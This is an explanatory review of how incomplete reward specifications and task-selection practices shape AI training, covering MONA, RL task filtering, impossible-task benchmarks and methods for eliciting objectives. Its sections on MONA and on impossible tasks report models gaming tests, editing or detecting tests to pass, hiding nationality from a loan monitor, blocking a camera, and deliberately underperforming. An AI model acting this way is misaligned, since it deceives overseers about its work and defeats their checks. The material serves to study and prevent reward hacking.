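In the literature review, an overseer who fails to ask for the reanalysis loses 5, the difference in value between a reanalysis and a summary. Failing to forbid copying loses the overseer 15, because they get a copy worth −10 instead of a summary worth 5. These numbers are invented, but there is a general reason to expect the second loss to be larger. If nobody asks for a better result, the overseer still gets the ordinary one and loses only the improvement, whereas a harmful act can destroy things that had nothing to do with the task. In the security tests,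 the task was to retrieve a piece of text, but the harm fell on outside organisations.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how such losses can grow. They model a person who values several attributes of the world, all competing for limited resources, and a proxy objective that includes only some of them. They prove that if optimisation of the proxy converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value.

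Their example is a content recommendation service whose total value is the sum of its advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. None of the four can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Each starts at 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, optimizing it raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to 0, so the total drops to about 14.1.

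The loss stops there because of the floor at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can grow without limit if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough and extreme gains elsewhere cannot make up for the fall. Their theorem applies whatever the reason for leaving an attribute out of the proxy. An overseer who believes that the system cannot affect community well-being, for example, would have a natural reason to leave it out.

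A benefit that nobody asks for can also be enormous. Marklund and colleagues mention a cure for cancer as something a designer might reward without knowing how to achieve it, and missing such a cure could be worse than most accidents. Their model allows benefits to be as large as harms, since worth runs from −1 to 1, but they picture good outcomes as rare, with almost all possible outcomes worth close to nothing and the present state of the world worth much more. If so, a powerful search among outcomes nobody considered is far more likely to find a loss than a gain. People can also ask for a missed benefit later, though they go without it in the meantime, whereas some harms are permanent.

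### Rewarding only what overseers foresee

If unforeseen options are mostly bad, one response is to train a system only towards steps whose value an overseer can see in advance. The cautious planner in inverse reward design applies similar caution when it chooses a route. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), builds that caution into training.

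Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it. If an odd early step leads to a high score at the end, training makes that step more likely, even if nobody understands why it worked. MONA instead chooses the action $a$ in situation $s$ that maximises

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The eventual result has no effect on the earlier step.

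Suppose the model first gathers material for the literature review and then writes it. Searching for papers gets an approval of 0.5, and opening the folder with the grader's notes gets 0. The finished review scores 5 if the model wrote it from the papers and 6 if it copied the notes. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 5.5 for searching and 6 for opening the folder, so the model learns to open the folder. MONA trains the first step on its approval alone, so the model learns to search for papers even if the overseer never forbade copying or thought of it.

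Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three tasks:

- **Programming.** A language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model wrote very simple tests that poor code could pass. MONA produced lower scores during training but better code, as judged by separate, high-quality tests.
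- **Loans.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on nationality, which a monitor did not catch. With MONA, it did about as well as anyone could without using nationality.
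- **Camera.** An agent on a small grid had to push one block into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw the block go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one block to cover the camera and then scored with both. The MONA agent pushed in a single block. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this contrast with the published code.

In the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same rewards, so the improvement did not come from better supervision. The tasks are artificial, though, because each has only two steps and the researchers told the programming model to write incorrect solutions at first so that training had something to improve.

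MONA works only if approval is based on a prediction of results. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the decision. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone. The more approval depends on real results, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each expected test and prints its answer. If the model could already see the grader's notes when it wrote the review, it could still earn 6 by copying them. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making steps small enough for an overseer to judge accurately. A model might also exploit the reward in ways that its training did not encourage, because removing the incentive does not guarantee how the model will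 behave.

The drawback is that the system also fails to learn good strategies that overseers do not understand. Farquhar and colleagues' example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer giving approval at the time would probably have marked it down. Similarly, an overseer who thinks models cannot reanalyse data would see downloading the data from 400 studies as a waste of time, so the model would never learn to do it.

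But the overseer does not need to be able to do the work. Farquhar and colleagues point out that judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, and the model could explain why a step is worth taking. An explanation might persuade the overseer that a reanalysis is feasible, though it would also give the model a chance to mislead them. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA does at least as well as an expert if approval equals the future reward the expert would expect to earn after the step, and that it finds an optimal policy if approval equals what the best possible policy would earn. MONA can therefore exceed human performance, but how far depends on the overseer's foresight.

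In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the stakes were low and developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking. Their argument for MONA applies to more capable systems with imperfect rewards. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a move that wins is good even if nobody understands it. But when a model's literature review gets a high score by a method nobody understands, the model may have discovered something valuable or found a fault in the rubric, and the overseer may be unable to tell which. It is then reasonable to give up some unexpected successes to avoid training the model to exploit such faults.

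## Training tasks chosen by what seems solvable

Overseers choose a model's training tasks as well as the grading standard, and they tend to leave out tasks the model seems unable to do. The overseer of the literature review could write a rubric that rewards a sound reanalysis and still never give the model a question that requires one. In large training runs, a program often selects the tasks by counting how often the model succeeds. This differs from feasibility filtering because it doesn't require anyone to have beliefs about the model, but the model ends up missing much the same abilities.

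### When every attempt fails

In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts receive the same reward, as when they all fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts all fail | Chance that 64 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 4% |
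| 1% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% |

Suppose a model can produce a sound reanalysis once in 1,000 attempts. A developer who sees it fail 64 times in a row might conclude that it can't do the task, but a model with that success rate would fail all 64 attempts 94% of the time. When a success does occur, it has a large effect, since one success among 15 failures gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.87.

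Many training programs discard tasks on which every attempt gets the same score. In *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, the model makes 16 attempts at each mathematics problem. The program drops any problem that all 16 attempts solve or all 16 fail, and draws more problems until the batch is full. This step, called dynamic sampling, raised the model's score on a competition mathematics test from 42 to 50 when added to the recipe's other changes.

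Dropping a group of failures loses nothing directly, and the same problem can come up again later. But *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that the replacements are mostly problems of medium difficulty. A problem with a 1% success rate would be kept only about 15% of the times it was drawn.

Removing a task before training starts is more permanent. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at companies that sell them training tasks. Several wanted the model to succeed on a task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. They have a financial reason to be strict, because a task typically costs between $200 and $2,000, and Barber and Denain cite one estimate that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task in training.

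### Second chances for hard tasks

Several recent methods try to keep hard tasks in training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) removes problems the model didn't solve after each pass through the data, but gives each one a 10% chance of returning in case the model has since learned to solve it. *Reinforce-Ada* spends more attempts on harder problems, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives extra weight to the rare correct answers. These methods still need at least one successful attempt.

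Hints can help a model solve problems that it has failed on every attempt. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (Zhu and Han, 2026), a small model failed 147 of 2,000 competition problems on all 64 attempts. A stronger model wrote out solutions to use as hints. With no hint, the small model solved 2.2% of the 147 problems at least once in eight fresh attempts. With the first quarter of the solution it solved 34%, and with the whole solution 85%.

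Zhu and Han trained the small model on 128 of these problems and gradually withdrew the hints. Each time the model solved a problem in at least half its attempts with a shorter hint, that length became the new maximum for hints on that problem. Across nine tests, the trained model averaged 47.3%, compared with 44.3% for a model trained on all 2,000 problems without hints and 36.8% before training.

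Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, got similar benefits using the opening steps of solutions from people or other reliable sources as hints. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adjusts the length of the hint to reach a chosen success rate. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites unsolved problems in easier formats and finds that the gains carry over to the original problems.

Hints let a model train on harder problems, but there is still a limit. Zhu and Han had to discard 11 of their 147 problems because the stronger model could not solve them either. For the literature review, someone would first have to produce at least the beginning of a sound reanalysis.

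### Failed, impossible or broken

A developer might drop a task because the model keeps failing it, because a person judges it impossible, or because the task is defective. Repeated failures are evidence about one model at one time, and the next model may do better. A person's judgement is a prediction and can be wrong from the start. A defect, such as a wrong answer in the key, will remain however good the model becomes.

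A success rate of zero can have several causes. *P1-VL* (2026), which describes training a model on physics problems, notes that the problem may require hard reasoning or the question may be malformed. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with no successes might be infeasible unless a second person had solved it without seeing the answer.

Many developers use a stronger model to check instead. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) describes a filter that removed nearly half of a data set's 815,300 problems because a stronger model failed each of them five times. The filter does not distinguish ambiguous problems from those that are too hard for that model. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) used two stronger models to check the answer key for its unsolved problems, but this cannot confirm the answer to a problem that those models also fail to solve.

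SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, shows how easily these reasons mix. Its tasks come from real requests to fix or extend open-source software. A model changes the code to meet the request, and hidden tests check the result. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks for defects and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found that 59.4% had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that was not given in the request. OpenAI therefore chose the tasks based on measured failure, and the engineers then judged whether each was possible by looking for defects.

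GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the task didn't mention, but the model remembered it from the software's release notes. The task was defective, as the engineers had judged, but they were wrong to expect that a model would fail it. A developer who kept every task with at least one success would have kept this one and rewarded the model for remembering the release notes instead of for programming.

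Estimates of how many tasks are broken also vary. Epoch AI estimated roughly 5% to 10% for SWE-bench Verified, but the tasks found to be flawed in OpenAI's review alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after an audit found that about 30% of that test's tasks are broken, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

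These tests are for finished models, but companies sell training tasks in the same form. If developers remove every task that models fail, they will lose some good hard tasks along with the broken ones, but if they keep them all, they will train models on some tasks that no honest answer can pass.

### How a missing ability can stay missing

Choosing tasks this way could create a loop. If overseers believe that models cannot reanalyse data, they will not ask for it. Developers will then have little reason to train models to do it, nobody will see a model do it, and overseers will keep believing that models cannot.

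The link between training and ability has the best evidence. Zhu and Han's 147 unsolved problems stayed in the training data for all 1,200 steps of ordinary training, but at the end the model still failed all eight attempts at more than 75% of them. Qu and colleagues call this a "pathological feedback loop", in which a model keeps improving on easy problems and stops learning from hard ones.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) found a similar limit in 20 released models trained with rewards for correct answers. Yang counted a problem as out of reach if the original model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong. On each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems, solving such problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the trained models' scores, after subtracting problems that went from solved to out of reach. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length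 limit or being right more often on problems the original model could already solve.

Some evidence suggests that users' requests influence which tasks developers train on. Barber and Denain report that companies such as Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can build training tasks from their users' data. If no user asks for a reanalysis, that data will not contain one. But developers also buy tasks from experts in many fields, so training can cover abilities that no user has asked for.

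The parts of this feedback loop that depend on people's beliefs are mostly conjecture. Neither the work on the gulf of envisioning nor Dandekar and colleagues' driving experiment measured whether people stop requesting an ability they think is absent. However, the loop can occur without those beliefs when a program selects tasks by success rate. The program drops tasks with no successes, so the model gets no practice that might change the result.

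Training on other tasks can make an unsolved problem solvable. In Zhu and Han's ordinary training run, about 24% of the unsolved problems became solvable within the first 400 steps, probably because the model was improving on the rest. Zhu and Han also kept 22 other unsolved problems out of training, and the model's success rate on those rose from 0.6% to 23.9% per attempt.

Qu and colleagues found much less transfer. They trained a model on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 easier ones, and it solved fewer of the hard problems than a model trained on the hard ones alone. Training concentrated on the problems where the model was already earning rewards. In a smaller experiment with one hard problem and one easy one, choosing a closely related easy problem helped somewhat, but progress was still slow.

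The two results may differ because Qu and colleagues' hard problems were harder, or because the models were different. Both models were small (1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters), so neither result shows how much transfer to expect in the largest models. For the literature review, training on statistics and programming might teach a model most of what a reanalysis requires, even if no training task asked for one, but the overseer would have to test this.

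### Asking for the impossible

The best argument for filtering out tasks that seem unsolvable is that training on them can reward faking. Suppose the model produces a sound reanalysis once in 1,000 attempts and a fake that fools the judge once in 100. Training would then reward ten fakes for every sound reanalysis. If a sound reanalysis were impossible, training would reward only fakes.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat when they cannot succeed honestly. The researchers took 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and changed the tests to contradict the instructions. In the "one-off" version, one test expected a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expected different answers to the same question. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions over the tests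 and not to edit the tests, so any model that passed had cheated.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, or that counted calls from a test and returned a different output on the second.

Cheating rates depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a looser prompt and 1% with one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. Letting models hand the task to a person also helped, cutting cheating on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

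In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar test on newer models, using 20 small programming tasks under six conditions.

| Model | Attempts with cheating | Cheating attempts that clearly reported the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | None to report |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | None to report |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
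| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

Ozer and Nti gave less clear instructions than Zhong and colleagues did. They told the model to follow the written task description, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. So some of what they counted as cheating may have been a model choosing between two instructions because it could not follow both, especially in the case of Kimi K3, which usually told the user what it had done. Gemini 3.6 Flash is harder to excuse because it never clearly explained the conflict.

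They then added guidance that the description took priority, that the model should leave a contradictory test failing, and that it could report the conflict. Cheating then stopped in all seven models, with no cases in 280 attempts. An overseer who assumes every test is correct would see no need for such guidance, because a conflict would seem impossible.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, whereas the two experiments above involved no training. The model's cheating rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks rose from 3% to 38%. Models that had first learned a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat. The experiment shows that models learn from being rewarded for faking. It doesn't show how often impossible tasks lead to such rewards, because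 the training tasks were exploitable but not necessarily impossible.

Hard tasks can also be a poor use of training even without cheating. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) reports training a model to find the object in an image that a person intends to use. When the training set contained only examples the model had failed, its accuracy fell slightly, from 61.7% to 60.8%, over 500 steps.

These results justify removing tasks known to be broken and being careful with tasks that merely look impossible, but not excluding the latter altogether. An overseer who wants a reanalysis could tell the model to report when it cannot do one, and have someone rerun the statistics before giving any reward. Such a report should earn less reward than a sound reanalysis, or the model could learn to give up on work it can do.

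### Targets that follow performance

Workers can also have a reason to look less able than they are. Bhaskar recounts in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that Soviet planners raised a factory's target in later years if it met or exceeded its current one. Suppose a factory can make 120 tonnes of steel a year, has a target of 100 and earns a bonus for meeting it. If it makes 120 tonnes, next year's target may be 120, and one broken furnace will cost it the bonus. If it makes 101, it gets the same bonus and the target hardly moves.

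Economists call this the ratchet effect. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models a firm that weighs the reward for doing well now against the harder targets that will follow. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) shows that when a planner cannot promise to ignore what a firm's output reveals, the firm may produce less to avoid more demanding terms.

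Bhaskar's own model is closer to an AI overseer's position, because neither the employer nor the worker knows at first how hard the job is. The employer cannot see effort, so when a worker shirks, the employer concludes that the job is difficult. An overseer who sees an AI model fail at a reanalysis could make the same mistake.

Developers also set targets by past performance when they drop tasks a model always fails and replace tasks it has mastered with harder ones. A model could therefore get a task dropped by deliberately failing it every time. Ordinary group-based training does not directly teach this, because it compares attempts at the same task and a deliberate failure scores below a success. The model would need some other reason to influence which tasks come next. Researchers have shown that AI systems sometimes deliberately underperform in tests where a high score would have unwelcome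 consequences, but this does not show that setting targets by past performance causes the behavior.

Competition may weaken the ratchet. In experiments with people, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (*Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, 2011) found that competition in the labour market almost eliminated an otherwise substantial ratchet effect. An overseer could try something similar by giving the same tasks to models from several developers. If one produced a sound reanalysis, the others' failures would no longer suggest that the task was impossible. This would work less well with copies of a single model, which might all fail for the same reason.

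## Ways to write down what is wanted before what is possible

An overseer who starts from what a model can do will probably write a standard that suits only that model. Some methods first ask people what they want, and others show them options they left out. Most of the experiments tested whether people could recover objectives they had forgotten or neglected, not ones they had ruled out as impossible.

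### Listing ends before options

In value-focused thinking, a method from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, people first decide what they want and then work out how to get it. Usually they gather the available options and pick the best. His article *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives the example of air pollution standards. The people who develop these standards usually compare concentrations of pollutants, but asking those affected what they care about would also bring up health, visibility and jobs.

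The method uses prompts to produce a list of objectives. Keeney, in *Improving Your Decision-Making*, suggests describing a perfect option and a terrible one, imagining what you might later regret, and asking why you set each constraint. He also suggests starting with a wish list. According to *value focused thinking a chapter by chapter summary*, a LessWrong post about Keeney's book, this can mean imagining how you would rank the options if there were no constraints. The overseer of the literature review could then ask for a reanalysis of the data without first deciding whether any model can do one. Describing a terrible review could also bring copied notes to mind.

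People then ask why each objective matters, which separates means from ends. Asking why the ten-paper summary matters could lead the overseer back to the question of whether the treatment works.

A later step could bring feasibility filtering back, because Keeney wants the final list to contain only objectives that the choice between options can affect. An overseer who thinks no model can reanalyse data might then delete the reanalysis. Keeping it and marking it as impossible for now would be safer.

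Keeney reports that business students thought of an average of 5.5 ways to improve an internship before listing their objectives. They added 3.9 when they used their objectives, and 5.7 when they considered each objective separately. He gives no figure for students who tried again without using their objectives, so the extra time may explain some of the gain. The figures also do not show whether a wish list recovers options that people had dismissed as impossible, although it targets those options more directly than the other methods here.

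### Getting people to list more

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, looked for ways to recover the objectives that people leave out. They first had students list what they wanted in a poster for their room, tick the relevant items on a master list, and explain why they had missed some. In 49% of the 78 usable explanations, students said they had thought too narrowly, and in 36% they said they had not thought enough. No category of explanation concerned objectives that had seemed unattainable, which is unsurprising because feasibility is rarely a concern when choosing a poster.

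In the first of three experiments, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for a dissertation topic. On a second page with category headings, such as personal objectives after graduating, they added 4.5 more and rated them almost as important as the originals (7.3 against 7.7 out of 9). The headings may have helped, or the students may just have benefited from a second try.

The second experiment gave 158 business students only one try at listing what they wanted from a business school. Students with no help listed 9.2 objectives and students with category headings listed 12.7, but students in each group later recognised 7.9 that they had missed. A third group saw four sample objectives and later recognised 10.8 that they had missed. The samples seem to have narrowed their thinking. Three of the four concerned reputation or rankings, so a more varied set might have done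 less harm.

In the third experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.39 objectives for an internship and then received one of six requests to add more. Five of the requests began with a warning that people typically list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first and that the missing ones matter just as much.

| Request | Objectives added | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
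| Review your list, no warning | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, add any under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning produced most of the improvement, and higher targets added to it. Adding category headings to the warning did not reliably help. Students rated the added objectives about as important as the original ones (7.23 against 7.28). However, these results measure how many objectives students wrote, and the second experiment shows that a longer list is not always more complete.

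Anyone who commissions a rubric could easily include such a warning. But it addresses forgetting, and an overseer who has considered a reanalysis and ruled it out would not feel they had missed anything. It might help to warn overseers instead that rubric writers often underestimate models, and to ask them for six things they would want if a model could do them. Bond and colleagues did not test a warning like this.

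### Suggestions from a model

A language model can also suggest objectives. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (2025), Simon and Siebert asked GPT-4o Mini for objectives for six decisions that decision analysts had already studied, such as how to plan for evacuating large buildings. They scored each list from 1 to 7 on nine qualities and had analysts from the original studies check the scores. The median score was 6.25 for how understandable the lists were but only 2.75 for completeness. The evacuation lists left out risks to rescuers, and the lists for self-driving cars left out speed and comfort. Keeney, who had written the evacuation study, still thought both of the model's evacuation lists were "better than most individuals could create".

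More detailed instructions barely helped. Simon and Siebert found similar problems with other models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Today's models are much more capable and might do better.

Simon and Siebert recommend a procedure with four steps:

1. People and a model each write a list, with the people going first so that the model's ideas do not anchor them.
2. People merge the lists, keeping whatever is essential and not redundant.
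3. The model improves the wording, and people group or remove overlapping objectives.
4. People check that the final list reflects what matters in the decision.

They illustrate this with a defence department's energy policy, reducing nine invented human objectives and twelve from a model to a final list of six. They did not test the procedure with participants.

A list written by a model could include options the overseer had forgotten or thought impossible. But if the model learned about AI mostly from descriptions of older systems, its list might leave out the options the overseer thought impossible.

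*iRULER* (2026) describes a system in which users write their own rubrics and get feedback from a model, which follows a rubric for rubrics. The feedback could make a vague criterion more specific, but it does not test whether the user has underestimated what the model can do.

*Rubricon* (2026) automates the whole process. A model drafts five rubrics, and the program keeps the one that best separates strong answers from weak ones. A model then writes answers to satisfy that rubric, and any faults or omissions in them become new criteria. If one of those answers copied the grader's notes, the process could reveal that the rubric doesn't prohibit copying, even though nobody had thought copying was possible. No person writes the rubric, but an overseer could review the same answers. Comparing answers during training can also fill gaps. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*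 (2025) reports that such comparisons often added criteria about evidence and reproducibility to human-written rubrics.

Criteria can also come from real results. Chen and colleagues describe a medical method that derives its criteria from patient outcomes instead of experts' expectations. The method does not rely on anyone's beliefs about a model, but its data cover only treatments that someone has tried.

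### Asking designers to choose between rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is designing a reward for a program that books flights. She wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best flight in her training examples, a $7 nonstop. Because it has never wrongly chosen an overnight flight, she forgets to penalise them, and the program later books one.

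Ordinary inverse reward design would learn from Alice's reward only that the $7 flight was the best of those examples. In the active version, she also chooses between two rewards that both ignore stopovers. One would lead to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight flight. Neither is her ideal flight, but her choice of the $8 one shows how much she dislikes flying overnight.

The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

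$$\text{gain} = \mathcal{H}[w] - \mathbb{E}_{r^*}\big[\mathcal{H}[w \mid r^*]\big]$$

Here $w$ is the designer's answer, $r^*$ is the true reward, and $\mathcal{H}$ measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program had the true reward, because people sometimes answer inconsistently. The best question therefore has an answer that the program cannot predict but the designer can give reliably.

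Suppose a program assigns a 50% probability to the overseer of the literature review wanting a reanalysis, and the overseer is asked to choose between two rewards. If both rewards lead to a summary, the overseer can only guess, so the answer provides no information. If one leads to a summary and the other to a reanalysis, a perfectly reliable answer provides 1 bit of information. If the overseer picks the reward they prefer only 90% of the time, the answer provides 0.53 bits.

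Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on choosing flights and navigating a small grid, with 20 questions per run. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small questions led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and actively chosen questions did better still. A program stood in for the designer and answered using the same choice formula the learner assumed, so the tests do not show how well real people would answer.

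The questions work regardless of why the designer left something out. If Alice had thought the program couldn't book overnight flights, the same question would still have revealed her preference. But Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot learn the value of a feature that never appears in the training environment. If engineers include in that environment only what they think a model can do, the reanalysis will not come up in any question.

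### Choosing where to test

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* also uses information gain, but to choose an environment. The program keeps a sample of rewards the designer might truly want. It estimates how much the designer's next reward would narrow down that sample on each of many possible roads, and proposes the road with the highest estimate. The designer watches the car drive there and revises the reward. If the reward left something out, the designer can add it as a new feature, and the method then reinterprets all the earlier rewards with that feature included.

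He and Dragan tried this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards over four rounds for each of three ways of choosing roads. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and driving off the road. The method led to fewer violations on average than choosing roads at random or by difficulty. In some of the cases the experts rated as most revealing, the car narrowly avoided a crash without committing any of the seven violations, so a checklist of known faults would have missed them.

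The method could show designers a manoeuvre they had forgotten or thought the car could not make, but only if the simulator can produce it. The simulated roads differed only in the positions of obstacles and other vehicles. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm can also generate questions about options that an overseer thinks impossible, but only about whether a state must be avoided or visited.

### Asking for a missing demonstration

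*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that learns from people who guide its arm. Someone might show the robot how to carry coffee, always keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at different distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been concentrating on the cup.

Merker and colleagues assume that a person produces movement $\tau$ with probability

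$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures feature $i$ of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how carefully they attend to it. If either $\theta_i$ or $\beta_i$ is zero, the feature has no effect on the movement, so the robot can't distinguish indifference from inattention.

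The method first uses a language model to remove features that seem irrelevant to the task. The robot then measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations, and compares that variation with simulations in which a program did or did not account for the feature. It names the features that people probably neglected, for example by saying it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. Finally, it gives the new demonstrations more weight for the features it named and less for the others.

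In the user study, 12 people taught a real robot arm under three conditions: the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, showed what it had learned before asking, or named the neglected feature. Merker and colleagues measured how much the true reward of the robot's choices changed, as a fraction of the range between the worst and best movements. The change was −0.018 without guidance, −0.016 after the robot showed its behaviour and +0.021 when it named the feature.

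The gain depended on the weighting. Without it, the demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the result by −0.017, no better than the other conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. They argue that only the explanation justifies the weighting, because otherwise there is no way to tell what people attended to. The explanations did direct attention, since most participants who received them reported emphasising the named feature, whereas those who watched the robot often misidentified the problem. But the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test how well the method detects neglected features with real people.

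The study concerns attention, not beliefs about feasibility, because Merker and colleagues told participants all four goals in advance. The method might make feasibility filtering worse. If an overseer demonstrates ten literature reviews and none includes a reanalysis, that feature does not vary. The method treats low variation as a sign of careful attention, so it could treat the absence of reanalyses as deliberate. The language model might also remove the feature at the start. It is prompted to keep only features that people would expect to cause clearly bad outcomes if ignored, and a good summary without a reanalysis is not clearly bad.

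| Method | When it acts | Who took part in the test | Could it recover an option thought impossible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-focused thinking | Before writing | Business students | Yes, with a wish list, but untested |
| Warning and target, from Bond and colleagues | Before writing | 295 business students | Unlikely, unless the warning mentions feasibility |
| Separate human and model lists, from Simon and Siebert | Before writing | None, one worked example | Yes, if the model suggests it |
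| *Active Inverse Reward Design* | During writing | Simulated designers | Yes, if the training environment contains it |
| *Assisted Robust Reward Design* | During writing | Simulated designers and 14 experts | Yes, if it can happen in the simulator |
| Targeted explanations, from Merker and colleagues | During learning | Simulated teachers and 12 people | Unlikely if nobody ever demonstrates it |

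### How suggestions change what people want

Showing people what is possible can also change what they want. In Merker and colleagues' study, naming one feature made participants' demonstrations vary more on the other features, which suggests they paid less attention to them. Szymanski and colleagues found that some themes became less common in people's new criteria after they saw an output, perhaps because seeing it narrowed their focus. They also cite a model in which people who see the same evidence revise their beliefs in similar directions. So if ten overseers watch the same impressive reanalysis and all add a criterion for it, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks.

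He and Dragan openly aim to influence what designers do next. Their program gains nothing from the designers' decisions, because it chooses roads only for the information they provide, but a model in training could gain from an overseer's decisions. Suppose the model can suggest one new criterion, worth one mark, and the overseer has a 50% chance of accepting it, whether it is for charts or for a sound reanalysis. The model can always add charts but manages a sound reanalysis only one time in ten. Suggesting charts would raise its expected score by 0.5 marks, and suggesting the reanalysis by 0.05. A model that chose suggestions to raise its score would suggest charts, and even if all its suggestions were honest, the overseer might never learn that the reanalysis was possible.

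This risk is hypothetical, and none of these experiments tested an assistant that could gain from the overseer's answer. Choosing questions by how much information they provide removes the incentive to influence that answer, but the assistant can still present options selectively. A question about fonts can provide as much information as one about patients' privacy, and the program can only generate questions about features that somebody has given it.

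### The cost of showing nothing

Overseers left alone to write down what they want will still be influenced by whatever they last saw a model do, perhaps an older model. Their lists will also be short. In the third experiment by Bond and colleagues, students asked for nine more objectives ended with about 11. According to Keeney's slides, students in that experiment ticked an average of 20.1 on the master list. One written objective could match several on the master list, so the real gap is smaller than the difference between these numbers. Still, seeing a list clearly helped people recognise objectives they had not written.

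Unneeded suggestions may waste relatively little effort. In the earlier example, the effort of writing and testing a criterion was counted as 0.5, and a reanalysis was worth 5 more than a summary. If only one suggestion in nine secured a reanalysis and the other eight led to useless criteria, the gain of 5 would still exceed the total effort of 4.5. That calculation doesn't include the harm a bad criterion can do in training, so overseers should still be able to reject suggestions easily.

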